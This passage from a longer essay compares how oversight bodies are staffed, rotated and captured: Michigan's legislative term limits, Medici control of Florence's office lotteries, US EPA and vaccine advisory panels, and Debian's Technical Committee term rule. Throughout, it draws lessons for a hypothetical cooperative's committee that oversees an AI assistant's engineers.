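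The states provide much more evidence than the two congressional intelligence committees. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Niemi and Rulison 2011) reports a total of 7,382 state legislators in 99 chambers. Of the 21 states that had adopted term limits, six had dropped them by 2003, because courts struck them down or legislatures repealed them. The other 15 kept limits of six to twelve years, usually for each chamber separately, and nine of those states let legislators return after a break.

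### Comparing states with and without limits

Kousser, in *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism*, explains why the states are useful to compare. Their legislatures all share power with governors and courts and elect members by district, and all but Nebraska's have two chambers. In the early 2000s, when he wrote, average income in the richest state was less than double that in the poorest. Term limits also took effect at different times from 1996 onwards, so researchers can track how one legislature changed while others had not yet lost any members to the limits.

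Even neighbouring states can have very different legislatures. Ohio has term limits and Indiana does not, but Ohio's legislature met for almost twice as long each year and had three times as many staff. If those staff made up for the experience Ohio lost, a simple comparison with Indiana would make term limits look harmless.

States did not adopt limits at random, either. Almost every limit began as a ballot initiative, in which citizens propose a law and voters decide on it. By late 2003, only four of the states that allow initiatives had never passed limits, and Louisiana's legislature was the only one to propose limits without pressure from initiatives. States with and without limits therefore differed mainly in whether they allowed initiatives, not in the quality of their legislatures, which reduces one possible bias. But states that allow initiatives may differ from the others in other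 ways. *K Street on main* (Strickland and Crosson, 2022) cites research that found about 17% more interest groups in states with direct democracy.

When a new law starts everyone's count on the same day, many people reach the limit together, which can also exaggerate the effects of term limits. In 1998, 60% of the people elected to Michigan's House of Representatives were new. If departures under the six-year limit had been spread evenly, only a third of the seats would have changed hands at each two-year election. Departures were still bunched together twenty years later. In *Evaluating the Effects of Term Limits on the Michigan Legislature* (2018), the Citizens Research Council of Michigan expected more than half the state's legislators to be new to their chamber in January 2019. Some of the damage in Michigan may therefore come from losing so many people at once. The cooperative's committee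 would avoid this if its nine overseers left one at a time.

### Where Michigan's legislators turned for information

In 1992, Michigan voters approved lifetime limits of six years in the state House and eight in the state Senate, with 59% of the vote. Sarbaugh-Thompson and Thompson studied the results in *Implementing Term Limits*, using 460 interviews over thirteen years. They and their colleagues at Wayne State University interviewed representatives every two years from 1998 to 2004, and senators in 2000, 2006 and 2010, according to the university's *Marjorie Sarbaugh-Thompson*. This let them compare what legislators said before and after the limits forced people out.

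Before term limits, local officials were an important source of information and guidance for legislators. Afterwards, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan, interest groups that recruit candidates became a key source. Term limits create regular vacancies, and these groups help decide who runs to fill them. A new legislator may therefore take office indebted to a group that is also ready to explain the issues.

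*Twelve-year study by Wayne State faculty shows term limits for Michigan legislators* (Wayne State University, 2010) reports that interest groups became more important as a source of "information and guidance" on a bill about school choice. Legislators also named lobbyists among the three strongest influences on whether a bill reached a vote in the full chamber. One bill is a small sample, and the university concluded only that lobbyists had kept their influence and may have gained more.

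Sarbaugh-Thompson explained the change in an interview for Michigan Public's *Research on term limits shows lobbyists, special interests win* (2017). She said that people with little time and little experience look for problems they can fix quickly, and have to find out from someone how to fix them. They leave harder problems to whoever comes next. Similarly, an overseer with three years on the cooperative's committee might press for a clearer layout for the assistant's summaries, which the engineers could deliver in a month, and never start a long investigation into the assistant's ranking weights.

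The Wayne State team's article *Legislators and Administrators* reports that monitoring state agencies was a low priority for legislators before term limits and a lower one afterwards. Legislators also became more confused about how to do it. Before the limits, legislators in certain posts gave monitoring a higher priority than their colleagues did, but this difference later shrank. Sarbaugh-Thompson told her university that many newcomers did not realise monitoring was part of the job.

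The interviews come from a single state, Michigan, where income per person, among other changes, fell from above the national average to below it over the same period, which made governing harder. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan accepts that nobody can fully separate the effects of term limits from those of other changes, but argues that the limits mostly strengthened existing tendencies.

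The Citizens Research Council of Michigan, in *Strengthening Michigan's Structure for Legislative Oversight*, blames weak oversight partly on term limits and partly on the lack of a regular process for agency heads to report to the legislature. If that process was always missing, its absence cannot by itself explain why monitoring declined. But experienced legislators may have known to call agency heads in without one, whereas newcomers had nothing to prompt them. The cooperative could give each new overseer a written list of duties and a calendar of required reports from the engineers, which would cost little and would not depend on anyone's memory.

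### What lobbyists and legislators reported

*Lobbyists' Views on Term Limits* (Moncrief and Thompson, 2001) reported on a survey of lobbyists in five states with term limits. *On the Outside Looking In* (2001), a longer article by the same researchers on lobbyists in five such states, reported that most agreed influence had moved from the legislature to the governor, state agencies and interest groups. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why clout of lobbyists is growing* cites a 2001 study from the journal that published the shorter article. In that study, 74% of lobbyists said legislators knew less about the issues than before, and more than 60% said interest groups had gained influence. In California, lobbyists were teaching new legislators about subjects from the tax code to federal welfare money.

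Lobbyists who have worked with both older and newer legislators are well placed to notice a decline in what legislators know. They are less reliable judges of their own influence, because they may exaggerate it to attract clients or play it down to avoid new restrictions.

Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006), in *The effects of term limits on state legislatures*, surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 and found that limits strengthened governors and the bureaucracy and weakened majority party leaders and committee chairs. An earlier survey by Carey, Niemi and Powell also suggested that governors, and possibly legislative staff, gained power. Neither study's main conclusions include interest groups among those that gained power.

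The 2002 survey found that interest groups and legislative staff had roughly the same influence in states with and without term limits, according to Wikisum's *Term limits in the state legislatures*, a set of graduate students' notes on a 2003 conference version of the paper. The notes also report no change for bureaucrats, but the published version reports that bureaucrats gained power, so the finding on interest groups deserves some caution. It still counts against a large, general increase in lobbyists' influence, because some of the people working in term-limited legislatures would probably have noticed one.

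A legislator first elected after the limits took effect has never served without them, and may consider it normal to learn about a bill from a lobbyist. Hills, Walsh and Ivacko (2022) surveyed 110 former legislators for *Former Michigan Legislators Overwhelmingly Favor Reforming or Abolishing Term Limits*. If they served again, 78% said they would not change how they dealt with lobbyists, 16% said they would spend more time with them because lobbyists know more about specific issues, and 6% said they would spend less. Some described lobbyists as an easy way to hear several sides of a question.

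The 2002 survey also had a response rate of only about 40%, and it compared different states at a single point in time. According to the Wikisum notes, governors may already have been stronger in the states that adopted limits. The campaigns for limits could also have changed how legislators described their work. Legislators in states with limits said they paid less attention to their own districts and more to other concerns, which was the answer supporters of the limits wanted. Other research that Niemi and Rulison review found that these legislators also spent less time on statewide needs.

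### Governors and the budget

The evidence that governors gained power includes budgets as well as opinions. Niemi and Rulison report that Kousser and the political scientist John Straayer examined budgets in selected states and found that term limits had caused "a significant erosion of legislative independence". Legislators had less incentive to check the governor's spending decisions and fewer resources for doing so. Budget records show what the governor requested and what the legislature approved, but they cannot by themselves show whether legislators approved a request because they agreed with it or because they were weak.

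Governors in nearly three-quarters of the states also face term limits, usually of two consecutive terms. Their advantage over legislators therefore probably comes more from full-time staff and from agencies whose employees stay for decades than from their own time in office.

To compensate, nearly all legislatures with term limits started training programmes for new members, and legislators tended to hire more experienced staff. Parties began to identify future leaders early so that they could prepare. In *Testing the Limit*, Butcher (2020) used 101 interviews and other data to compare legislatures about two decades after the limits began to force members out, and concluded that they had largely adapted. Many of the less favourable studies describe the first few years, when legislators and staff were still adjusting. Niemi and Rulison (2011) doubted that training could fully replace lost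 time on the job.

The laws do not seem to have become clearly better or worse under term limits, although quality is hard to measure. In California, bills became broader and more complex, perhaps because legislators relied more on staff to draft them. If so, the limits gave more influence to staff, who were not subject to them, and an outsider reading the bills would have seen nothing wrong.

### Fewer clients for well-connected lobbyists

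The best evidence that turnover weakens some lobbyists comes from state registers of lobbyists and their clients. Many lobbyists work for several clients at once, and they attract clients partly by advertising their relationships with powerful legislators, which are useful on almost any issue. A 1996 study found 220 state lobbyists who represented tobacco and health interests at the same time, so it is unlikely that all of them were selling expertise on one side of a policy.

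Strickland and Crosson reasoned that if legislators leave more often, such relationships lose value and clients should be less concentrated among a few lobbyists. To measure concentration, they drew a network for each state and year in which every client is a point. A line connects two clients if they share a lobbyist. With g clients, there are g(g − 1)/2 possible pairs. If E is the number of lines, the density of the network is

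E ÷ [g(g − 1)/2]

They illustrate this with the first 20 entries on Alaska's register for 2000, which contain 20 different clients and therefore 190 possible pairs. Three lobbyists had two clients each, making three lines, so the density is 3/190, or 0.016. The first 20 entries for 2020 contain 18 clients, with 153 possible pairs and 11 lines, so the density is 11/153, or 0.072. These excerpts are too small to show how lobbying in Alaska changed.

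Counting pairs makes the measure sensitive to large client lists. For example, one lobbyist with ten clients creates 45 lines. If two lobbyists split those clients evenly, they create only 20 lines in total, and density falls by more than half.

Strickland and Crosson applied the measure to registers from 1986 to 2013. Average density nearly doubled, from 0.017 in 1989 to 0.032 in 2011, as turnover in most legislatures declined. When the share of new legislators in a state rose by about ten percentage points, density fell by about 0.0046. In a state with 100 clients and a density of 0.05, that fall would reduce the number of lines from 248 to about 225. An extreme increase in turnover, from 10% to 40%, would reduce the number to about 181.

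The study also found that states with term limits had densities about 0.0053 lower than similar states without them, or about 26 fewer lines among 100 clients. The difference is about a third of the average increase between 1989 and 2011, so limits appear to have slowed the concentration of lobbying without reversing it.

The estimates for turnover hold when each state is compared only with itself over time, so permanent differences between states cannot explain them. Strickland and Crosson also accounted for staff spending, party dominance and lobbying laws. But the registers do not show what clients paid, whom lobbyists met or whether they changed any votes. A hospital association might drop a well-connected lobbyist and send its own expert to teach the newcomers about hospital funding. Density would then fall even if the association had gained influence.

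### Influence through access and through information

Lobbyists can influence legislators through access, when a legislator takes a lobbyist's call and listens sympathetically because they know each other. They can also do so through information, which legislators rely on when they have no better source or no time to find one. Turnover can weaken influence through access and strengthen influence through information, which would explain why the registers and the Michigan interviews seem to disagree.

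Strickland and Crosson suggest this reconciliation themselves. Niemi and Rulison describe new legislators who are more suspicious of lobbyists than their predecessors were but need more information from them. Long-serving lobbyists complain that they have to form new relationships and explain the same issues again after every election. Other research shows how much a single relationship can be worth, finding that when a US senator leaves office, lobbyists who used to work for that senator lose an average of more than $180,000 in revenue.

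Turnover also makes it harder to exchange favours over time, as it did in Abbink's bribery experiment. Bruce Cain, a political scientist, told The Christian Science Monitor that lobbyists in California could no longer offer a favour now in return for one later, because "there is no later on." The newspaper reported that some lobbyists responded with threats and abuse, so weaker relationships did not always make lobbying more honest.

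The table shows which findings rest on people's accounts and which rest on records.

| Finding | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan legislators relied more on interest groups and monitored agencies less | Legislators' accounts of their own work, before and after limits | One state, with other changes at the same time |
| Interest groups gained influence | Opinions of lobbyists in five states | Lobbyists have an interest in the answer |
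| Governors and agencies gained influence; interest groups apparently did not | Opinions of legislators in all 50 states | States may have differed before the limits |
| Legislatures lost independence over budgets | Budget records in selected states | Approval can reflect agreement |
| Clients became less concentrated among a few lobbyists | Lobbying registers | Registers do not measure influence |

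On information, the Michigan interviews deserve more weight than the surveys, because people usually describe their own work more reliably than they judge who holds power in a state. The registers are better evidence about access. But none of these studies measured both kinds of influence in the same legislature over the same years, so this way of reconciling their findings is plausible but unproven.

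In the cooperative, rotating the overseers would weaken the engineers' access to them but make the engineers' information more valuable. The second effect could be worse than in a state legislature, where a new legislator can hear from both a hospital lobbyist and an insurer with the opposite interest. The overseers could similarly ask both the managers and the warehouse staff to comment on the content of the assistant's merger summary. But unless they had analysts of their own, they could ask only the six engineers how the assistant produced it.

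### Michigan's twelve-year limit

In November 2022 Michigan voters approved Proposal 1, a change to legislative term limits that the legislature had put on the ballot. A person can now serve twelve years in total, in either chamber or divided between them. The proposal also required state officials to disclose their finances. California and Arkansas had already relaxed similarly strict limits to let legislators serve all their years in one chamber.

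The new rule shortens the longest possible career in Michigan's legislature, which was previously six years in the House plus eight in the Senate, but it doubles the time a person can spend in the House. If representatives need two years to learn the job and all stay until the limit, the experienced share of the House would rise from 67% to 83%, by the formula used for nuclear inspectors. The real increase will be smaller because many representatives lose elections or leave for other offices.

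Most former legislators had wanted such a change. In the survey by Hills and colleagues, 67% favoured amending the old limits and 27% favoured abolishing them. The most common suggestion for a new limit was twelve years. Their experience is relevant, but 68% said they would have run again if the law had let them, so many had a personal reason to dislike the old rule.

There has been little time to evaluate the change, because the first representatives to stay beyond the old six-year limit began their additional terms in January 2025. If the distinction between access and information is right, Michigan's legislators should gradually rely less on lobbyists to explain bills, and clients should become more concentrated among the lobbyists who know the legislators best. Researchers could test the first prediction by repeating the Wayne State interviews. Testing the second would take more preparation,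 because Michigan does not make lobbyists renew their registration each session, and its register still links them to clients they may have stopped representing years ago.

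## Control over appointments in Medici Florence and US science panels

In Michigan, interest groups gained influence partly by recruiting candidates for the seats that term limits kept opening. The Medici, a banking family, had far more control over vacancies in Florence, a republic they dominated from 1434 to 1494. Its highest officials served for only two to four months at a time. The Medici seldom held these offices themselves, but they strongly influenced who could be selected for them. US officials have recently remade scientific advisory panels by changing who was eligible, letting members' terms run out and, in one case, dismissing every member.

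### How Florence filled its offices

Three bodies shared executive power in Florence. The most important, the Signoria, had nine officials (a standard-bearer of justice and eight priors), who served two months. Two colleges advised it, one with 12 members who served three months and one with 16 who served four. The city therefore had to fill (9 × 6) + (12 × 4) + (16 × 3) = 150 places a year.

*Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture* (Belloc, Drago and colleagues, 2022) explains how it did so. About every five years, neighbourhoods and guilds submitted lists of citizens, and a commission voted on each name in a process called a scrutiny. The commission consisted of the current members of the three bodies and 80 other prominent citizens whom the government selected.

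Officials put the names of those who passed into separate bags for different offices, neighbourhoods and groups of guilds, so that every draw would keep a balance among them. According to Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview* of the Florentine records, officials kept the bags locked in a church sacristy and opened them in front of the government. A notary then drew the names. A man whose name came out could take his seat only if he was alive, in the city, old enough and up to date with his taxes. Otherwise the notary drew again.

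He also could not have held the same office in the previous 12 months, or a seat on either of the other two bodies in the previous four months. A former official's relatives had to wait eight months.

These rules spread office widely. Belloc and colleagues count 10,375 terms between 1393 and 1479, and those who served did so about three times on average. But the notary could draw only people who had passed the scrutiny, which strongly favoured insiders. Kent's *The Florentine Reggimento in the Fifteenth Century* (1975) analyses the scrutiny of 1433. In seven of the city's 16 districts, the lists separate major-guild candidates whose families had an established claim to office from those who had no such claim and whose own names had never come up. Of the candidates with a claim, 230 of 1,029 (22%) passed, compared with six of the 452 others.

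Governments had also begun to select among the people who passed. From about 1387, half the priors from the major guilds came from a small separate bag, the *borsellino*, which held the names of men the government considered loyal. The notary had to draw fewer names from this bag to find someone eligible, which suggests that officials had chosen the names in it carefully.

### From the Albizzi to the Medici

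The draw was still unpredictable enough to bring down Florence's rulers. Expensive wars in the 1420s forced the city to borrow, and Cosimo de' Medici, the head of the family, became its largest lender. In September 1433 a government that included allies of the rival Albizzi family banished him. A new scrutiny followed, but officials combined the new bags with old ones from as far back as 1391, so people approved by earlier governments could still be drawn. The Signoria drawn in August 1434 included friends of the Medici. It called an assembly of citizens, which approved a special commission (*balìa*) that recalled Cosimo and exiled the Albizzi leader.

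The Medici ordered new bags, which removed the names that previous governments had approved. They also relied on the *accoppiatori*, the officials who filled the bags. In many years, though not all, the *accoppiatori* chose the Signoria *a mano* ("by hand"), leaving so few names in its bags that the draw amounted to an appointment. The notary still drew the names in public, and the Signoria's nine members still left office after two months.

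Nicolai Rubinstein's *The Government of Florence under the Medici*, first published in 1966, is a detailed history of these controls. Belloc and colleagues draw on it to explain why so many citizens accepted the controls. A new tax survey in 1427 had made more families pay taxes, and some of those families wanted a share of the offices. The Medici let many of them in. They also put the names of people too young to serve into the bags, as a sign that they might belong to the elite one day.

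The Medici used special councils to bypass the ordinary offices when they needed to. In 1480, two years after conspirators tried to murder Cosimo's grandson Lorenzo, a new Council of Seventy took over some of the Signoria's powers. People still rotated through the Signoria, but it had less power than before.

### What the Florentine records show

Belloc and colleagues combined officeholding records with tax surveys from 1427, 1457 and 1480 and a list of the main families' loyalties in 1426. Judged by turnover alone, Florence became slightly more open as the Medici rose. Seats were, if anything, less concentrated among a few families after 1426. Over the next three decades, 145 families that had held no seats between 1393 and 1426 took about a fifth of the seats.

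The names drawn from the bags show control over appointments that turnover hides. Belloc and colleagues looked for families whose names were drawn significantly more or less often than others. Between 1393 and 1426, only three of the families drawn unusually often had a known loyalty, one to the Medici and two to their opponents. Between 1427 and 1456, every such family with a known loyalty belonged to the Medici's network. The same was true from 1457 to 1479, when the families drawn unusually rarely were all opponents of the Medici if their loyalty was known.

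Holding office also became more closely linked to wealth. Each additional term a man served between 1393 and 1426 was associated with a position about one percentile higher in the 1427 wealth ranking. Holding office does not seem to have caused even this small difference. When Belloc and colleagues used only the variation in service that came from how often the notary drew a man's name, which was close to random at the time, the link fell to zero.

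Under the Medici, each additional term served between 1427 and 1456 was associated with a rank 2.85 percentiles higher in 1457, and each additional term served between 1457 and 1479 with a rank 4.54 percentiles higher in 1480. At the later rate, a man who served three more terms than another would rank about 14 percentiles above him.

Loans to the city probably account for some of this wealth. Florence paid lenders about the same interest whatever their faction until the Medici took control, then paid significantly more to the Medici's allies. If a third of the link between office and wealth came from officials taking public money for themselves, as Belloc and colleagues assume, this cost the city between 2.75% and 10.6% of its direct taxes.

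The later wealth estimates are weaker evidence of cause than the early one. Once the accoppiatori were choosing people, the draw no longer separated the effect of office from the reasons someone got it. The middle period also begins seven years before Cosimo's return, and a family's loyalties could have changed in the fifty years after 1426. The interest rates are more direct evidence because they show that the city treated lenders differently according to their faction.

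The board could point out that it regularly appoints new people to the oversight committee, as the Medici could have done with Florence's offices. The cooperative's members would learn more from a list of all applicants, with the reasons for each rejection.

### The Environmental Protection Agency's ban on grant-holders

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relies on committees of outside advisers, many of them scientists, to review the evidence behind its rules. In 2017 it declined to reappoint many advisers when their terms ended. That October the agency's head, Scott Pruitt, issued a directive that barred anyone receiving an EPA grant from serving. The directive also called for more advisers from state, tribal and local governments, a wider geographical spread, and "fresh perspectives by regularly rotating membership", according to GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019). GAO, the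 Government Accountability Office, studied the nuclear inspectors under an earlier name.

One reasonable argument for the ban was that a scientist who needs the agency's money may hesitate to criticise it, just as an auditor may hesitate to criticise a client. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Rejects Trump Reforms of EPA Science Advisory Committees* explains that Pruitt and others also believed the committees were biased toward regulation. Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) summarises the reply from former EPA officials, who argued in court briefs that competition for the grants was so strong that the winners were likely to be leaders in their fields. Because the agency directed its grants toward new environmental problems, the recipients also became the experts on those problems.

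None of the directive's four principles barred scientists who worked for industries the EPA regulates, although federal ethics rules still applied to them. The ban therefore removed candidates who might favour the agency but kept others who might favour the companies. Florence's rule against tax debtors could have worked in a similar way, since Belloc and colleagues cannot rule out that officials sometimes used it to reject political opponents.

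GAO found that the EPA had followed its usual appointment process for most of its 22 advisory committees, but not for two that advise on environmental rules, the Science Advisory Board and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. The files for 20 appointments to these two committees in the 2018 fiscal year lacked the documents in which staff explain whom they consider best qualified. Without those documents, nobody could tell from the files whether Pruitt's officials had overruled the staff, or why.

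The EPA called this finding inaccurate and said the changes were within its administrator's discretion and had improved the process, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump’s EPA Skipped Ethics Reviews for Several New Advisers, Government Watchdog Finds*. GAO also found that no ethics official had certified 17 of the 74 financial disclosure forms it reviewed, but it did not examine whether any of the advisers concerned had a conflict of interest.

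Only four of the 18 committees that GAO could compare over time had changed notably in turnover, regional spread or the kinds of employers members worked for. But the number of university researchers fell sharply on key committees within 15 months, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *GAO Report on EPA’s Science Advisory Panels*. An administration that wants different advice may need to change only the few committees that matter most to it.

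Two federal courts dismissed challenges to the directive because they thought they had no power to review it. Appeals courts reversed both decisions in the spring of 2020. One held that the EPA had not adequately explained why it had abandoned its earlier view that grant-holders could give unbiased advice on matters unrelated to their grants (Justia's *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020)). A third court, in New York, struck down the ban on 15 April.

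National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out* points out that the New York ruling did not require the EPA to reopen the membership of any committee. Advisers appointed while the ban kept out their competitors could therefore remain. The ban had lasted about two and a half years by then, and could continue to influence the committees' advice until those advisers' terms ended.

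### The removal of the vaccine advisers

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices in one day. The committee recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and also affects who can get them. A federal programme that supplies children's vaccines buys from a list the committee establishes, and veterans' benefits follow its schedule, as the government noted in *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026).

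Kennedy said the committee was "plagued with persistent conflicts of interest" and that it had approved every vaccine put before it. But AJMC (2026), a medical journal's news service, cites peer-reviewed research that found reported conflicts among federal vaccine advisers had been falling for 25 years and were at historic lows in 2024. Even if some of the 17 members had conflicts, removing all of them at once punished the others for belonging to the same committee.

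The experts' fixed terms did not protect them. If 17 seats have staggered four-year terms, for example, someone who waits for vacancies needs three annual rounds of appointments to fill a majority. Kennedy replaced members without waiting for vacancies. He largely chose people who had also criticised vaccines, according to NPR's *Federal judge halts RFK Jr.'s changes to children's vaccine policies* (2026). The new committee voted to weaken the recommendations on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns and on COVID-19 vaccines.

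In January 2026 the CDC also cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children, without going through the committee. The number fell from 17 to 11, according to the educational website History of Vaccines. An organisation may prefer to bypass its advisers even when it controls their appointments.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025. On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointments, the committee's votes and the shorter childhood vaccine schedule. Federal law requires such committees to be balanced, and Murphy found that Kennedy had chosen "distinctly unqualified" people (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). Murphy thought only about six of the 15 members at the time had meaningful experience with vaccines. He also criticised Kennedy for skipping the "rigorous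 screening" that earlier candidates had gone through (Groom Law Group, *Court Stays the Updated Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*).

The part of the ruling on appointments concerned how Kennedy had chosen the new experts and did not reinstate the old ones. The administration appealed only that part, arguing that the committee no longer had enough members to make recommendations on flu shots and other vaccines. At a hearing on 6 October, the appeals court's chief judge said Murphy had not explained why he was legally justified in blocking the appointees. By then the committee had not met since the March ruling and had cancelled two meetings.

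The lawsuit stopped the replacements, but it left nobody doing the committee's work. The cooperative could prevent such a gap by letting dismissed overseers stay in office until an outside arbitrator upheld their dismissal. If the board suspected one of them of leaking members' data, it could suspend that person's access in the meantime, as long as the rules barred it from suspending several overseers at once.

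### Nomination, staggering and protection from removal

A ban on reappointment would not have helped in any of these cases. Pruitt would have had the same vacancies to fill when the EPA advisers' terms ended. Kennedy did not wait for terms to end, and Florence already barred quick returns to office. The table covers three other safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it could have prevented | What it would have left open |
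|---|---|---|
| Someone independent nominates candidates | Medici allies filling the bags; Pruitt and Kennedy choosing advisers without a staff or outside shortlist | Kennedy emptying the vaccine committee |
| Terms end on different dates | One round of expiries replacing a whole body, as happened to the Signoria every two months | The Medici controlling every round; Kennedy dismissing everyone at once |
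| Removal requires a proven cause | Kennedy removing 17 experts without a case against each one | The EPA letting terms run out |

Staggering terms only gains time, so it depends on the other two safeguards. A rule on removal needs a narrow definition of cause. If "conflict of interest" could apply to a committee as a whole, Kennedy's stated reason might have counted as cause. Even the stricter rule that Jonas Schuett and his co-authors proposed for company ethics boards would not have helped the EPA's advisers, or Mike Turner on the House intelligence committee, because their terms had ended.

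Independent nomination is the hardest of the three to arrange, because someone has to choose the nominators. After expelling the Medici, Florence suspended the lottery in 1495, and a new council of more than 3,000 citizens chose officials through electors who could not hold office. This stopped electors from choosing themselves, but not from choosing their friends. The cooperative could apply the same rule to a nominating panel and let different groups, such as warehouse staff, ordinary members and a professional association of engineers, each fill some of its places. The board would then have to pick overseers from the panel's shortlist.

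### Drawing overseers by lot

Alternatively, the cooperative could draw its nine overseers by lot from everyone qualified and willing, so that nobody chooses them. The Florentine evidence offers some support for this, since office had no measurable effect on wealth while the draw was close to random. Belloc and colleagues also note that Italian cities with lotteries seem to have kept their self-government longer, though they call this evidence anecdotal. Some cities instead relied on an outside governor with a fixed term, who might seize power, as happened in Milan.

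However, a fair draw from a biased pool gives a biased committee, and an observer who watches only the draw won't detect the bias. Suppose 1,000 people qualify, and 300 of them would side with the cooperative's managers. If the cooperative draws nine at random, the managers' supporters have about a 10% chance of winning a majority of at least five. If the people who vet candidates find reasons to reject half of the other 700, the supporters make up 300 of the remaining 650, and their chance of a majority rises to about 41%. If the vetters reject four-fifths of the 700, it rises to 88%.

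Abolishing the vetting would remove this risk, but a committee that oversees an AI system needs some members who can understand its logs and test results, so someone has to judge which candidates can. A published test with a fixed pass mark would leave less room for favouritism than a vote on each candidate, although whoever wrote the test could still make it suit a particular kind of engineer.

The drawback of frequent draws is that they give any one group more chances to win a majority. If all nine overseers changed every two months, as the Signoria did, a group with a 10% chance of a majority in each draw would have about a 70% chance of winning a majority at least once within two years. Florence banished Cosimo under one set of officials and recalled him under another a year later. Such reversals gave whoever was in power a strong reason to control the next draw. In 1502 Florentines elected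 a standard-bearer of justice for life to try to make their politics more stable.

The cooperative could draw one overseer a year for a nine-year term. The managers' supporters would still have about a 10% chance of holding a majority at any given time, but control of the committee would take years to change. The draws would also be rare enough for members to check each one.

In Florence, the old bags of names kept the Albizzi's allies from fully controlling who was drawn. The cooperative could protect its pool in a similar way by letting everyone who qualified stay in it for ten years, and could publish the list so that people would notice if their names disappeared. A board that took control of the vetting would then have to wait years before its own choices made up most of the pool. If someone drawn from an old list had died or lost interest, the cooperative could draw again, as the Florentine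 notary did.

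## Rotation and handover among software maintainers in Debian and xz Utils

Debian, a free operating system that volunteers develop and run, has rotated the members of its Technical Committee since 2015. The committee settles technical disputes among roughly a thousand developers, which makes it the closest working example of rotation on a body that oversees software. Debian does not limit how long the developers who write and ship the software can stay. A smaller project, xz Utils, handed maintenance to someone who turned out to be an attacker.

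### What the committee can decide

Debian distributes software in packages, and each package has one or more maintainers who decide what goes into it. Debian's constitution (2022) allows the Technical Committee to set technical policy, decide matters where developers' responsibilities overlap, and give advice. The committee can also overrule a maintainer, but only by a majority of at least three to one. When all eight members vote, six must vote to overrule, so any three members can block it.

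The committee acts only as a last resort, and it chooses among solutions that others have proposed and discussed rather than designing its own. Debian's developers can override it by a 2:1 majority in a project-wide vote.

The committee must debate and vote in public, except when discussing candidates for its own seats. A newcomer can therefore read the record of earlier disputes, and can also read the disputed code without asking its maintainer for access. The Senate's staff, by contrast, had to rely on computers that the CIA controlled.

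### Why developers wanted turnover

Before 2015, members of Debian's technical committee served until they resigned or were removed. In *Maximum term for tech ctte members* (May 2014), Anthony Towns listed how long each of the eight members had served. Ian Jackson had served for 15 years and Bdale Garbee for 13, and the average was more than seven. Towns had left the committee himself in 2009. He did not criticise anyone's work, but he wanted a way to leave that felt more like success than resigning or being "hounded out".

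Russ Allbery (2014), one of the eight, replied that rotation would bring in fresh perspectives, break up any group-think, and let senior developers spend more time on the software. He said the committee chose new people very cautiously because they effectively served for life, and that it could take a chance on more candidates if a poor choice would leave after four years.

That year was also bitter for the committee. In February it chose systemd, a program that starts and manages other programs, as Debian's default. The chair had to break a tied vote, according to Linux Magazine's *De soap gaat door*. In November, Jackson, Allbery and Colin Watson all announced that they were leaving.

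### The two options on the ballot

*Term limits for Debian technical committee members* (Corbet, 2014) pointed out that a simple four-year limit would have removed six of the eight members of Debian's technical committee at once. Developers therefore looked for a rule that would remove at most two members a year, but they disagreed about whether resignations should count towards the two. According to a message in Debian's discussion that November, only three members would be left if two terms expired in January on top of the three resignations.

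Lucas Nussbaum (2014), in *[SUMMARY] Maximum term for tech ctte members*, then Debian's elected leader, compared six possible rules. Two of them reached the ballot, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2014).

| | Option 1 (adopted) | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Service needed on 1 January | More than 42 months | More than 54 months |
| Whose terms expire | The two longest-serving people, if they have served that long | The same, but one fewer for each resignation or removal in the past 12 months |
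| When they leave | 31 December of that year | At once |
| Wait before returning | 12 months | 12 months |

Developers preferred Option 1 by 133 votes to 75. It also beat the alternative of further discussion by 208 to 25, well above the 3:1 majority required for a constitutional amendment.

Option 2 would have kept the committee's size steadier, but it would also have let a group protect a long-serving ally by having a newer ally resign. Under Option 1, a resignation does not extend anyone else's term, and members whose terms are expiring have a year to finish their work and look for successors.

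The committee recommends its own new members to Debian's leader, who can accept or reject each one. Towns worried that four people could agree to keep reappointing one another, and suggested an "anti-Cabal measure" under which nobody could return until someone else had joined. The 12-month waiting period is a simpler way to prevent this, although someone can still serve about five years, take a year off and come back, as one of the drafters confirmed in a Debian discussion (2014).

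### How the rule applies to eight people

On 1 January 2026, the committee's two longest-serving members, Helmut Grohne and Matthew Vernon, had both served more than 42 months, so their terms end on 31 December 2026.

On 1 January 2027, Matthew Garrett will be the longest-serving member and will have served more than 42 months. Stefano Rivera and Timo Röhling, whose appointments Debian announced together on 3 July 2023, are next in seniority but will be two days short of 42 months, so only Garrett's term will end that year. Rivera and Röhling will leave at the end of 2028, after almost five and a half years. If they had joined a week earlier, one of them would have had to leave with Garrett in 2027. Debian breaks such ties by treating whoever has been in the project longer as more senior.

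A member who passes 42 months of service just before 1 January generally serves about four and a half years, and one who passes that point just afterwards serves about five and a half. A member with two more senior colleagues may serve longer. With eight seats and an average stay of about five years, 1.6 seats open each year (8/5). This fits the Debian Technical Committee's estimate, in its July 2026 slides *Meet the Technical Committee*, that it needs one or two new people a year.

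The calculation is easy to get wrong. David Prévot joined in January 2026 and will pass 42 months in mid-2029, so by the constitution's wording his term should end in December 2030, but the slides give 2031. The cooperative could avoid such confusion by announcing each overseer's last day when the overseer is appointed.

### The committee since 2015

Garbee and Steve Langasek were the first to leave under the rule, at the end of 2015. Garbee had given up the chair that March to make the transition easier. In *Term Limited*, Garbee (2016) called the change "a non-event" for the project, which he thought was how it should be. By the end of 2017, everyone who had been on the committee in May 2014 had left.

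The lists of former overseers show 18 departures from 2015 to 2025. Fifteen were on 31 December, never more than two in the same year. Nobody on the committee in July 2026 had served an earlier term, so the right to return after a year has had little effect so far.

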